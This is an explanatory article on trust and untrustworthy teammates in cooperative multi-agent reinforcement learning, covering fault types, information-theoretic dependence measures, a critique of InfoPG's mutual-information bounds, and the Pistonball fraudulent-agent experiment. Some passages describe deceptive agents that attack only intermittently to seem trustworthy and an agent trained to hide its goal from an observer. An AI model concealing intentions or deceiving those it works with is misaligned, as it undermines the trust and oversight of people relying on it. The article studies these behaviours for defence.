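# Trust and untrustworthy teammates in multi-agent learning

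## What is an untrustworthy teammate, and what is trust for a learning agent?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error how to act in a shared environment. An agent is any program that takes in information and chooses actions, such as the controller of a robot, a player in a video game, or a language model working on part of a larger job. In the cooperative version, the agents form a team. Fung, Hailes and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* that work on such teams has often assumed that every member functions properly for as long as the system runs. Real teams can break that assumption when a sensor fails, an intruder takes over one of the machines, or a member turns out to be working for somebody else. Researchers who study trust in these teams want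 to know whether the other agents can notice a bad member, stop it from steering them, and still finish the job.

### How a team of agents learns

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) sets out the standard model. At each time step, all agents choose actions simultaneously. Each agent then receives an observation, and the team as a whole receives a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. Each agent has only a partial view of the state of the world, so it usually benefits from remembering its past observations and actions. Partial observation also makes trust an issue, because an agent that saw everything would have little use for its teammates' reports and could check any it received.

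A policy, written π(a | h), is an agent's rule for acting. It gives the probability that the agent takes action a after history h. The probabilities of all possible actions after a given history form the agent's action distribution. For example, a robot at a fork might go left with probability 0.75 and right with probability 0.25, and it learns by changing these probabilities.

Policy gradient methods change them directly. The policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters ψ, and after an action the learning algorithm shifts the parameters a little. Leaving out a factor that discounts later steps, the update is

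ψ ← ψ + α · A(h, a) · ∇ log π(a | h)

The last term is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more probable, and α sets the size of the step. A is the advantage, Q(h, a) − V(h), where Q is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards, and V is what it can expect from the situation on average. If going left is worth 6 to the robot and going right is worth 2, the situation is worth 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5. Left has an advantage of +1 and right has an advantage of −3, so the update makes left more likely and right less likely. The agent does not know these values at first, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate V from experience. The algorithm then approximates the advantage as the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next situation, minus the estimate for the present one.

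Agents in many of these systems can also send messages. Konan, Seraj and Gombolay (2022), in *Iterated Reasoning with Mutual Information in Cooperative and Byzantine Decentralized Teaming*, represent communication as a graph in which each agent is a point and two agents can share information only while a line joins them. Lines can appear or disappear as agents move. Unlike in Amato's setting, each agent receives its own reward and uses it to update its own policy. No central party compares the agents' records.

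### Four kinds of bad teammate

An agent is untrustworthy if its teammates would do better not to rely on its actions or messages, whatever the cause. Fung and colleagues likewise call an agent "unreliable" whether its device is dead, its connection is bad or it sends wrong information, and they note that the cause is difficult and often impossible to know beforehand. The cause still matters because it determines what the agent is likely to do next.

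A *randomly faulty* agent makes errors that serve no purpose. The "fraudulent agent" of Konan and colleagues is of this type despite its name, since it acts at random and training cannot change it. Some of these faults are much easier to see than others. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026), a paper on networks of AI agents, contrasts a crash, which everyone can see because no answer comes back, with an answer that is fluent and well-formed but wrong. Nothing marks the second kind of answer as wrong, so it is discovered only if somebody checks.

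A *Byzantine* agent may deviate in any way, including the most harmful, while appearing to function. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) includes misconfigured, malfunctioning and hijacked machines in this class, along with machines that pursue some unknown goal, such as harm for its own sake. The category describes the worst possible behavior more than its cause. A method with a proven guarantee against Byzantine agents also covers randomly faulty ones, but the reverse does not hold. Success against a teammate that acts at random is weak evidence that a method will work against one that chooses when to do harm.

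The name comes from a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Generals surrounding a city must reach a common decision, but they can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. In the precise version, a commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants, who then compare notes. Lamport and colleagues look for a procedure that satisfies two conditions: all loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent. Traitors may do anything, and the commander may be one of them. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, and a fellow lieutenant tells him the commander said "retreat". One of the two is lying, but the lieutenant can't tell which from the messages. The two conditions require the loyal generals to act together despite the traitor, but not to identify him.

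The *self-interested* agent, or defector, gains for itself by not cooperating. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in games where apples are limited and an individual does better in the short run by defecting, although everyone would be better off if all cooperated. A defector is more predictable than a Byzantine agent. Aiyer and colleagues define it as an agent that departs from the agreed procedure if and only if it profits, so changing the payoffs can change its behaviour, whereas incentives cannot fix a fault such as a jammed motor. They also explain that defectors cannot simply be treated as Byzantine, because methods for Byzantine faults need a limit on the number of bad members, and no such limit is credible where every member might gain by cheating. Hammond, Chan and colleagues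 (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, similarly distinguish miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, in which their goals differ.

A *deceptive* agent leads others to act on something false. Hammond and colleagues trace deception to private information, since the deceiver must know, or be thought to know, something the others cannot see. Deception is defined by method rather than motive, so this category overlaps with the others. A defector may lie for profit, and a Byzantine attacker may lie to do damage. A deceiver also doesn't have to lie all the time. *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (2025) models malicious agents that each decide at every step whether to attack, with a probability that can depend on the agent's own past and on what its accomplices are doing. Between attacks, such an agent can look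 just like a trustworthy teammate.

### Trust as a belief and trust as dependence

*Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) distinguishes two meanings of trust. Reliability trust is one party's estimate of the probability that another will do something on which the first party's welfare depends. Decision trust is the willingness to depend on the other party in a given situation, even though the outcome may be bad.

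An agent can depend on a peer it believes is unreliable, or decline to depend on one it believes is reliable. Jøsang illustrates the first case with an old rope that looks rotten. People told to climb down it from a third-floor window in a fire drill will refuse. If the house is really burning and the rope is the only way out, the same people will use it, though they think it no more reliable than before. For the second case, Jøsang cites Falcone and Castelfranchi, who describe someone who thinks a partner very reliable but still declines to depend on them because a failure, however unlikely, would do intolerable damage.

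*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2019) distinguishes the belief that another agent is able to do a task from the belief that it is willing. A faulty robot lacks the ability, and a defector lacks the willingness. *Belief Revision and Trust* (2014) distinguishes two ways of depending on another agent, believing what it says and letting it act on one's behalf. An agent may stop believing what a teammate says and still need that teammate to help carry a table.

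For a learning agent, trust is more usefully defined by behaviour, as the degree to which the agent lets its choices depend on a peer's messages or expected actions. A neural network trained by policy gradient may not contain a separate estimate of how reliable its neighbours are, and any such estimate would be hard to find. One can test the network's dependence on a message much more easily, by changing only the message and checking whether the action distribution changes. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) takes the same approach to language models. It infers trust from how seldom a model spends resources to check a partner's work, and makes no claim about what the model believes internally.

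Some systems give each agent an explicit trust score for each peer, which the agent updates from experience. In the design of Fung and colleagues, the score is 1 or 0, and an agent can disregard all messages from a neighbour with a 0. The score matters because it controls whose messages the agent uses. If the score fell but the policy kept using the messages as before, the agent's trust, in the behavioural sense, would not have changed.

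The behavioural definition does not distinguish between the reasons an agent might ignore a peer. The peer may have lied, or its messages may describe something the agent can already see. Low dependence is therefore not evidence of suspicion until one has ruled out the possibility that the messages were redundant.

### Measuring how much one agent depends on another

Dependence can be measured using three quantities from information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty in units called nats. For a variable X that takes value x with probability p(x), it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x). A fair coin has entropy ln 2, about 0.69 nats, and an outcome that is certain has entropy zero. Mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), is how much knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X, and it is zero if the two are independent. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)], measures how much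 a distribution p differs from another distribution q, and it is zero only when they are the same.

If a sender says "left" or "right" with equal probability and a receiver copies the message 90% of the time, the receiver goes left half the time overall, so its action has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Once the message is known, the action probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is about 0.33 nats. The difference, 0.37 nats, is the mutual information between message and action. The KL divergence gives the same figure. The receiver's action distribution after hearing "left" is (0.9, 0.1), its distribution averaged over messages is (0.5, 0.5), and the divergence of the first from the second is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. In general, mutual information is the average of this divergence over all messages.

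| Receiver's habit | Chance of going left after "left" | Chance of going left after "right" | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.69 |
| Copies 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| Ignores the message | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Does the opposite 90% of the time | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.37 |

The last row needs careful reading because mutual information measures dependence, whether or not the receiver obeys. A receiver that has learned to do the opposite of what a habitual liar recommends depends on the liar exactly as much as a faithful follower would. A high value also doesn't mean that the dependence helps.

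Jaques and colleagues built a training signal from the KL version. They computed the action distributions a second agent would have had if the first agent had acted differently, and averaged them over the alternatives. They then rewarded the first agent for the divergence between that average and the second agent's actual distribution.

However, counting how often messages and actions go together does not show whether an agent uses the messages it receives. Two agents that both see a door open may both walk towards it, so one agent's message about the door will predict what the other does even if the other never reads it. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages are statistically related to what it sees or does, from positive listening, where a message changes another agent's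 behaviour. In their experiments with simple matrix games, agents learned to send messages that predicted their own next moves but had no effect on other agents.

Mutual information can also miss a listener's dependence on messages. Lowe and colleagues describe a game with payoffs drawn at random each round, in which one player truthfully announces its move and the other picks the best reply. The second player depends heavily on the announcement, but the best reply to "left" is sometimes left and sometimes right, so over many rounds the mutual information between message and action is zero. To detect the dependence, they hold the situation fixed, change the message, record how the action probabilities change, and only then average over situations. A later survey, *Emergent Language* (2024), lists this "causal influence of communication" as a direct measure of positive listening.

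### Detecting, ignoring and bypassing

The literature often conflates three things that a team with a bad member might achieve, though each can happen without the others. The team might detect the bad agent, meaning that the other agents can tell which one it is. It might stop depending on that agent, so that the bad agent's messages no longer change the others' action distributions. Or it might bypass the agent, completing the task in a way that does not need it.

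Aiyer and colleagues show why detecting a fault and withdrawing cooperation are separate. If a computer signs a promise to store a file and later signs a reply containing the wrong data, the two signatures together prove to anyone that it broke the promise. If it stays silent, its partner can accuse it, but a third party cannot tell a fair accusation from a false one. Their system still lets the partner refuse service to the silent computer, even though no one has established who was at fault.

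Chen's experiment with language models separates the three in another way. Four agents play a puzzle game in which checking a teammate's answer costs a coin and acting on a wrong answer can be fatal. Whenever nobody acts, the game eliminates someone at random. Three of the agents run the model under test, and the fourth follows a script. After the scripted agent had failed once, in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at that agent, against 7% for a version of the model with no memory of earlier games. Claude Opus 4.6 also checked more than it did with a flawless partner, but it spread the checks over the whole team, with 25% going to the scripted agent against 24% without memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash relied on no one, checking almost six times a game even when the scripted agent never erred. It came last in every scenario with failures, and 99% of its deaths came from the penalty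 for indecision.

Ignoring a bad agent works only if the other agents can complete the task without it. In an example from Fung and colleagues, nine agents on a grid must agree on a value while one of them keeps broadcasting the wrong one. Its neighbours stop listening to it, and the other eight reach agreement because they can still communicate with one another. If the bad agent had been the only link between two halves of the team, ignoring it would have left the halves unable to communicate.

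Most experiments in this field report the team's reward, but reward alone doesn't show why a team did well with a bad member. The team may have identified that member, may have learned to ignore all messages, including the good ones, or may be doing a task in which that member hardly mattered. Lowe and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in communication. When one algorithm gets more reward than another, its agents may be communicating better, or they may simply be acting better.

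## How does a policy gradient teach agents to stop listening to a fraudulent teammate?

In the fraudulent-agent experiment, Konan and colleagues trained the agents with InfoPG (Informational Policy Gradient), in which each agent learns what its neighbours intend to do before it settles on an action. No agent keeps a trust score and no separate program looks for faults, so an agent can come to distrust a neighbour only through ordinary learning, as rewards change how much the neighbour's intentions affect its own action probabilities. Konan and colleagues expected a second version, Adv. InfoPG ("Adv." stands for "Advantage", not "adversarial"), to cope better with a bad teammate.

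### From a first guess to a final action

InfoPG takes its structure from k-level reasoning, a theory of how people with limited foresight think about one another. Suppose that many players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. Level-0 players pick at random, so their average is about 50. A player at any higher level assumes that everyone else is one level lower and picks the best response, so a level-1 player picks 33 and a level-2 player picks 22.

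The human player imagines the others' reasoning, whereas InfoPG agents send each other their actual guesses. One time step goes as follows:

1. Each agent forms a first guess at its action from its own observation alone.
2. It sends the guess to its neighbours in the communication graph and receives theirs.
3. It revises its guess, using its own previous guess and the neighbours' previous guesses. The agents repeat the exchange and the revision until they have done k rounds.
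4. The last revision gives the agent's action distribution. It draws an action from this distribution and carries it out.
5. The agent receives its own local reward and uses it to update its own policy and critic.

The guesses are lists of numbers from inside the agents' neural networks, not named actions such as "up", so each agent has to learn what its neighbours' numbers imply. An agent also can't check a neighbour's guess against the action that follows, because the guess doesn't commit the neighbour to a particular action.

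The number of communication rounds determines how far a bad agent's influence can spread. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, are in a line, and only adjacent agents can communicate. With one round, A receives B's first guess, which B formed without hearing from anyone. With two rounds, A also receives B's revised guess, which reflects what C sent to B. If C is fraudulent, its noise can therefore reach A through B. A can protect itself by giving less weight to B, but B is honest, so A would do better if B learned to disregard C.

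The update in step 5 follows this gradient, which Konan and colleagues give in their conference slides:

∇J(θ) = E[ G(o, a) · Σⱼ ∇ log π(a⁽ᵏ⁾ | a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, aⱼ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, …, o) ]

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, o for the agent's observation and a⁽ᵏ⁾ for its action after the last round. One round earlier, the agent's guess was a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ and neighbour j's was aⱼ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾. The sum runs over the neighbours the agent can currently reach, E is an average over the agent's experience, and G measures how well the action turned out.

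This is the ordinary policy gradient, except that the action also depends on the neighbours' guesses. A learning step therefore changes the probability of an action given what the neighbours were intending. If an agent moves up after a certain guess from its neighbour and the result is bad, a negative G makes it less likely to move up the next time it receives a similar guess.

The two versions differ in G. In Adv. InfoPG, G is the advantage, which can be positive or negative. The training algorithm for plain InfoPG first passes the advantage through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Plain InfoPG therefore learns only from actions that turned out better than expected.

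### Why it matters whether an agent learns from bad outcomes

Suppose an agent can either rely on an erratic peer or act alone. Relying on the peer gives a reward of +1 with probability 0.6 and −3 with probability 0.4. Acting alone always gives +0.5. We set the critic's estimate to zero to keep the arithmetic simple, so each reward is also the advantage.

| Choice | Average push with all advantages | Average push with negative advantages clipped |
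|---|---|---|
| Rely on the peer | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 |
| Act alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The full update correctly makes acting alone more likely, but the clipped update makes relying on the peer more likely, because it includes the frequent small gains and omits the large losses. An agent that kept learning this way would end up always relying on the peer and lose an average of 0.6 per step.

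A critic that learns reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If the critic's estimate always equals the current policy's average payoff, the clipped update stops increasing the agent's reliance on the peer once the agent relies on it about 68% of the time. The average push toward each choice is then 0.75, so the agent stays there. It receives an average of −0.25 per step, compared with +0.5 if it never relied on the peer.

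The problem is caused by clipping, not by a lack of negative values. If we add 3 to every payoff in the example, relying on the peer yields 4 or 0 and acting alone yields 3.5. With the baseline still at zero, there is nothing to clip, and the update favours acting alone by 3.5 to 2.4. Because the two probabilities must add up to one, the stronger push towards acting alone lowers the probability of relying on the peer.

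This complicates the explanation in the slides, where Konan and colleagues define G for plain InfoPG as the action's value Q, with the condition that Q is never negative, and conclude that InfoPG moves only towards greater mutual information between agents. But if rewards are never negative and nothing is clipped, using Q gives the same average update as using the advantage, because subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average policy gradient unchanged. The two versions differ because the ReLU acts on advantages, after the algorithm has subtracted the critic's estimate.

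Clipping can also be useful. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses it to address relative overgeneralization, in which an agent gives up a good action because its teammates have not yet learned their part in it. One test is the "penalty game", where two agents each choose among three options. The best combinations score 10, a safe combination scores 2, and a mismatch can score −100. Against a partner who still chooses at random, an option that could score 10 averages (10 + 0 − 100)/3 = −30, while the safe option averages about 0.67. An ordinary learner therefore settles on the safe option before its partner has had time to learn. Over 25 repetitions, three standard methods scored 50 and the clipped method scored 250, the maximum possible. On 19 more complex tasks, in which simulated robots had to move or cooks had to share a kitchen, the clipped method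 beat strong alternatives on 13 and matched them on the rest.

Early in training, a fraudulent teammate has much the same effect as one that is still learning, since both spoil actions that would have worked with a competent partner. Optimistic updates, which overlook these bad results, make sense if the teammate will improve, but a fraudulent agent never does. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such updates can lead to a worse solution when rewards are random in a misleading way, and a teammate that acts at random makes everyone else's rewards random.

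They also prove that the best policy is a fixed point of their method, so an agent that has reached it will stay there. However, the proof uses the average advantage of each action, whereas a learning agent clips outcomes one at a time. In the example above, an agent that had almost stopped relying on the peer would start to rely on it more again, because the occasional +1 would be better than the usual 0.5 and the clipping would remove every −3.

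As a compromise, Zhao and colleagues shrink negative advantages instead of discarding them. They multiply them by a number η between 0 and 1, where 0 gives full clipping and 1 gives the ordinary update. In the example with the critic fixed at zero, any η above 1/12 makes acting alone win. In one of their kitchen tasks, an η of 0.8 worked as well as full clipping, but in a task with a simulated running robot, performance improved steadily as η fell. They also describe "lenient" learners, an older approach in which agents begin by overlooking bad results and gradually shift to judging actions by their average reward. That schedule seems well suited to a team that can't yet tell whether an erratic member is a beginner or a fraud, though Zhao and colleagues left random rewards to future work.

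*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this kind of optimism as risk-seeking. Each agent averages over what its teammates might do, but gives more weight to joint actions with higher expected returns. On this view, a clipped learner gives the peer's failures too little weight, even if it correctly estimates how often they happen.

Learning only from successes also narrows an agent's behaviour quickly. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports this for language models trained on tasks whose answers a program can check. The entropy of the models' outputs fell rapidly when they trained only on successes and stayed higher when they trained only on failures, and the paper concludes that both kinds of sample are essential. If the same holds for a team of agents, clipping would also do harm by narrowing an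 agent's actions around following a peer. The agent would then seldom try anything else, so it would have few chances to find out that it would do better alone.

### Learning to ignore noise

A policy gradient can teach an agent to ignore a random message without any special mechanism for trust. In a small example, the right action is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the agent earns +1 for choosing it and −1 for choosing the other. Two teammates each send the agent a message of +1 or −1. The good peer's message, m_g, matches the right action 90% of the time, while the fraudulent agent's message, m_f, is chosen uniformly at random.

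The agent's policy has one weight for each message, w_g and w_f. They set its log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of choosing +1 divided by the probability of choosing −1:

log-odds = 2(w_g·m_g + w_f·m_f)

A weight of zero means that the message has no effect, so w_f represents how far the agent trusts the fraudulent teammate. Averaged over all messages, the agent's expected reward is

R = 0.4 [tanh(w_g + w_f) + tanh(w_g − w_f)]

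where tanh is an S-shaped function that is steep near zero and levels off at −1 and +1. One term covers the cases in which the two messages agree, and the other covers those in which they disagree.

The weights start at w_g = 1 and w_f = 0.5. When the good peer recommends +1, the agent follows that recommendation with probability 0.95 if the fraudulent agent happens to agree and 0.73 if it disagrees. The expected reward is 0.55, but it would be 0.61 if w_f were zero.

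The slope of R with respect to w_f gives the direction of learning:

∂R/∂w_f = 0.4 [sech²(w_g + w_f) − sech²(w_g − w_f)]

where sech² is the steepness of the tanh curve. At the starting point, this is 0.4 × (0.18 − 0.79), or about −0.24, so the update reduces w_f. The slope for w_g is about +0.39, so the same update increases the agent's trust in the good peer. Agreement from the fraudulent agent helps little, because the agent was already fairly sure and the curve is nearly flat there. Disagreement costs more, because it pushes the agent back to the steep part of the curve. The messages are random, so agreement and disagreement are equally common, and on balance the noise costs reward.

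As long as w_g is positive, the slope has the opposite sign to w_f, so learning moves w_f towards zero whether the agent starts out following the noise or doing the opposite. If the bad agent's message were wrong 90% of the time instead of being noise, the learning agent would learn a negative weight for it.

The policy gradient teaches an agent to ignore a fraudulent teammate only once the agent has begun to rely on a good source, which could be its own observation. If the agent gives the good source no weight (w_g = 0), its expected reward is zero for every value of w_f, the weight it gives the teammate. The gradient with respect to w_f is then also zero, so the agent doesn't learn to reduce that weight.

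The signal also weakens when the agent already relies heavily on the good peer. At w_g = 3 and w_f = 0.5, the slope is only about −0.009, so w_f may barely change for a long time. This has little effect on behaviour, because when the good peer recommends +1, the fraudulent message moves the probability of following only between 0.993 and 0.999. Someone who inspected the agent's weights might conclude that it still trusted the fraudulent teammate, but a test of its behaviour would find almost no dependence.

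In this example, the agent still learns with clipping. With the critic's estimate at zero, the clipped update counts a right action as +1 and a wrong one as 0 instead of −1. This halves the average update but keeps its direction, so the slope for w_f becomes about −0.12. Clipping misled the agent in the earlier example because each of the peer's failures lost three times as much reward as a success gained. Whether plain InfoPG can learn to ignore a fraudulent teammate therefore depends on the task's rewards as well as on the teammate.

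The example covers only messages. A fraudulent teammate's random actions can still lower everyone's reward after the others have stopped listening to it.

### Do the bounds on mutual information explain the learning?

Konan and colleagues explain the difference between their two versions in terms of mutual information. They argue that plain InfoPG always pushes mutual information between neighbours upwards, while Adv. InfoPG raises it when cooperation goes well and lowers it when cooperation goes badly. Mutual information is hard to calculate for large networks, so they derived a lower and an upper bound on it:

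π log π ≤ I ≤ 2 log |A| + 2 log π

Here I is the mutual information between two agents' policies, |A| is the number of available actions, and π is the probability an agent assigns to its action given its neighbour's action. In this account, a positive advantage raises π, which raises both bounds, and a negative advantage lowers both.

The lower bound is never positive, because the logarithm of a probability is at most zero. Mutual information is always at least zero, so the bound places no further constraint on it. Raising the bound from −0.3 to −0.1, for example, does not force mutual information to rise.

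The paper's upper bound on mutual information has to refer to the agent's most probable action. With three actions, any action with a probability below 1/3 would give a negative upper bound, but mutual information can't be negative. For the most probable action, the bound is valid but loose. Mutual information can't exceed ln 3, or about 1.10 nats, and the bound is higher than that, so it rules nothing out, once the top action's probability passes about 0.58. A tighter bound follows from the agent's remaining uncertainty after hearing a message, which is at least −log π, where π is the top action's probability. If this probability is the same after every message, mutual information is at most log |A| + log π, which is half the paper's upper bound.

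More seriously, neither bound depends on whether the agent is listening. The table compares four agents, each with three actions. Their neighbour sends one of three equally likely messages, each recommending a different action.

| Agent's habit | Lower bound (nats) | Upper bound (nats) | Actual mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, whatever the message | −0.31 | 1.18 | 0 |
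| Gives 0.6 to the recommended action and 0.2 to each of the others | −0.31 | 1.18 | 0.15 |
| Always takes the same action | 0 | 2.20 | 0 |
| Always takes the recommended action | 0 | 2.20 | 1.10 |

The bounds change with how sure the agent is of its action, whatever the reason, so an agent that ignores its neighbour can have the same bounds as one that follows it. An agent that learns to act confidently on its own observation while ignoring a fraudulent neighbour will raise both bounds.

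The derivation assumes a uniform prior, meaning that before the agent knows its neighbour's action, it is equally likely to take any of its own. Konan and colleagues defend this assumption in an appendix. The usual argument for a uniform prior is that it favours no action before anything is known about the task, and a network with random initial parameters may well start out close to it. But training moves the agent away from uniform. For example, a trained robot that can see a wall on its left will seldom turn left, whatever its neighbours intend.

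The link between confidence and mutual information also depends mostly on this assumption. If an agent were equally likely to take each action before it heard from its neighbour, any confidence it had afterwards would have to come from the neighbour. The agents in the first and third rows of the table, which are confident without listening, would then be impossible. But an agent that has learned to disregard a fraudulent teammate should look like one of them. The assumption is therefore least suitable in the case for which Konan and colleagues recommend Adv. InfoPG.

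A negative advantage also doesn't always reduce mutual information. For example, an agent with two actions that copies its neighbour half the time has zero mutual information with that neighbour. If copying keeps turning out badly, the agent may learn to copy only 10% of the time. Every one of those updates came from a negative advantage, yet the mutual information has risen to 0.37 nats, because the agent now usually does the opposite of what its neighbour does. This wouldn't happen with a neighbour that acts at random, since doing the opposite would be no better than copying.

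Adv. InfoPG may still do what its designers wanted. The toy example gives a simpler reason to expect this, because relying on noise lowers reward and a policy gradient reduces behavior that lowers reward. If mutual information with a fraudulent agent falls during training, the fall is a result of this process and need not help cause it. The slides also report that mutual information rose during training with Adv. InfoPG, with some fluctuations, but that finding is about particular training runs and does not follow from the bounds.

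### Two earlier uses of mutual information

Earlier researchers had added mutual information, or a quantity equal to it on average, to the objective that agents were trained to maximise. Jaques and colleagues gave an agent a reward of αe + βc, where e is the reward from the environment, c is the agent's causal influence on others, and α and β weight the two. The influence term is a KL divergence that measures how far the first agent's action shifts another's action distribution. Its average equals the mutual information exactly, so no bounds are needed.

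In a small grid-world test of the influence reward, one agent was shut in a box, and another could either let it out or keep eating apples from an endless supply. The free agent never opened the box when it had an ordinary reward, but opened it in 88% of trials when it had the influence reward, because releasing the other agent greatly changed what that agent could do.

To compute its influence on other agents, an agent has to know how they would have responded to actions it did not take. Jaques and colleagues first read this from the other agents' policies during training. They later removed the need for this access by giving each agent a "model of other agents" (MOA), a network that learns to predict the others' next actions from what the agent sees. Konan and colleagues used this version as their MOA baseline. In Cleanup, a game in which agents must clean a river before apples will grow,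 teams with the MOA version collected a total reward of 392, against 89 for a standard method. In Harvest, where apples stop growing back if agents pick too many, the MOA teams scored 588, against 485 for the standard method.

The influence reward goes to the agent that influences others, whereas in InfoPG the listening agent learns. A fraudulent teammate that acts at random and can't be trained won't respond to any reward for influence, so the listeners have to protect themselves. In an experiment with explicit messages, Jaques and colleagues trained the speaking part of each agent with the influence reward but the acting part only with reward from the environment. They argue that a listener is free to ignore a message that isn't useful, which is the same mechanism as in the toy example. Their results fit this argument. An agent's influence was above its own average in fewer than 10% of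 time steps, and agents that were influenced more tended to earn more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

They also note that outside the message channel, an agent may influence another in uncooperative ways, such as by getting in its way. They add that lying brings no advantage in their games because the agents meet repeatedly, so a liar would lose its influence over time. This may not hold for agents that meet only once. In some runs of the first experiment, the researchers also rewarded the influenced agent, which sometimes helped. With a fraudulent teammate, this would be risky because it would reward an agent for following noise.

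Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, used mutual information to control what an agent reveals. In their setting, an agent called Alice knows which of several goals carries the reward. Another agent, Bob, does not, and has to work it out by watching her. Alice learns to maximise

E[r] + β · I(A; G | S)

where r is her own reward and the second part is the mutual information between her action A and the goal G in a given state S. If β is positive, she learns to make her goal obvious, and if it is negative, she learns to hide it. She trains alone, with no model of Bob.

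The mutual information in this formula can be estimated without bounds. It is the KL divergence, averaged over goals and states, between Alice's policy for a given goal and the average of her policies over all goals. Konan and colleagues could in principle have similarly compared an agent's distribution given its neighbour's guess with its distribution averaged over guesses. An agent that was confident but ignored its neighbour's guess would then have scored zero.

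Strouse and colleagues first tested Alice on a five-by-five grid with one possible goal in each upper corner. With a positive β, she moved towards the correct side from her first step. With a negative β, she went straight up for as long as she could before turning, which hid the goal without making her journey longer. Bob, who trained afterwards by watching her, took about 30% longer to reach the goal when she hid it than when she shared it. In another game, Alice could pick up a key that opened only one door, which revealed her goal, or take a longer route to fetch a master key that opened both doors. When trained to hide her goal, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs, even though the longer route reduced her reward.

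Mutual information limits what Bob can infer. If it is zero, he can't do better than chance. Even if it is high, he may not be able to decode what Alice's behaviour reveals.

Strouse and colleagues assume that Alice knows beforehand whether Bob is a friend or a foe, since somebody must choose the sign of β. A team with an unidentified fraudulent member lacks that knowledge. Some later methods penalise mutual information with every teammate throughout training, which can also weaken useful dependence on the good members. In Adv. InfoPG, each agent's rewards determine how much it comes to depend on each neighbour, without anyone choosing a sign.

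## What did the agents in the fraudulent-agent experiment learn to do?

Konan and colleagues ran the fraudulent-agent experiment in Pistonball, a simulated game in which a row of pistons has to move a ball to the left wall. Each piston can only move up and down, so neighbours have to coordinate their heights to move the ball along. The experiment used five pistons, compared with 20 in the current standard version from PettingZoo, a public collection of multi-agent games. The middle piston was the fraudulent agent. It acted at random throughout training, while the other four learned as usual.

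The paper numbers the pistons from 0, so the fraudulent one is piston 2, with piston 1 on its left and piston 3 on its right. The conference slides call the same piston number 3. The numbers below are the paper's.

Piston 2 sends noise to pistons 1 and 3. It may also physically block the ball, which has to get past it, if the piston is too high when the ball arrives.

Each piston earned a local reward for the ball's movement above it. Piston 3 therefore gained from sending the ball left across its own stretch, but received nothing for the ball's later movement over pistons 1 and 0. There was no separate reward for identifying the bad piston or getting around it.

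The pistons received images as well as messages. In PettingZoo's description of the game, each piston observes an image of the two pistons (or the wall) next to it and the space above them. By that description, piston 3 can see piston 2's height, so an honest message from piston 2 would mainly add its next move.

### The scores

Without a fraudulent piston, InfoPG scored 7.47 and Adv. InfoPG 7.33, while MOA, the earlier method based on models of other agents, scored 4.10. With the fraudulent piston, Adv. InfoPG earned the most reward of the three. Konan and colleagues show the fraudulent-piston results as learning curves rather than in a table, so the size of the gaps is harder to read than the ranking.

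Comparing Adv. InfoPG with plain InfoPG is more informative than comparing either with MOA. The two versions earned nearly the same reward in the normal game, so if Adv. InfoPG does better once a teammate is fraudulent, the obvious explanation is that it learns from bad outcomes and plain InfoPG does not. MOA was already more than three points behind when every piston was honest, so its lower reward in the fraudulent condition is weak evidence of how well it copes with fraud.

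The runs with the fraudulent piston used a different batch size (the amount of experience behind each update) and a different limit on the size of the gradient than the normal game, so piston 2 may not account for the whole difference between a method's scores in the two conditions. The near-tie between InfoPG and Adv. InfoPG also comes from the normal game's settings. A limit on the gradient could affect the two methods differently, since very bad outcomes produce large updates in Adv. InfoPG and none in InfoPG. Running the normal game again with the settings from the fraudulent-piston runs would remove this doubt.

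Konan and colleagues say in their slides that Adv. InfoPG did better because the agents learned not to maximise mutual information with the fraudulent piston. Reward curves can't establish what the agents learned, so we have to look at how they responded to each other.

### The launch over piston 2

Konan and colleagues analysed one episode in detail, with snapshots at steps 0, 10, 25, 32 and 37. In it, piston 3 sits between the fraudulent piston, piston 2, and an honest one, piston 4. Piston 3's action distribution stayed the same after it received a message from piston 2, but after a message from piston 4, more of the probability went to fewer actions. During the episode, pistons 3 and 4 together launched the ball over piston 2.

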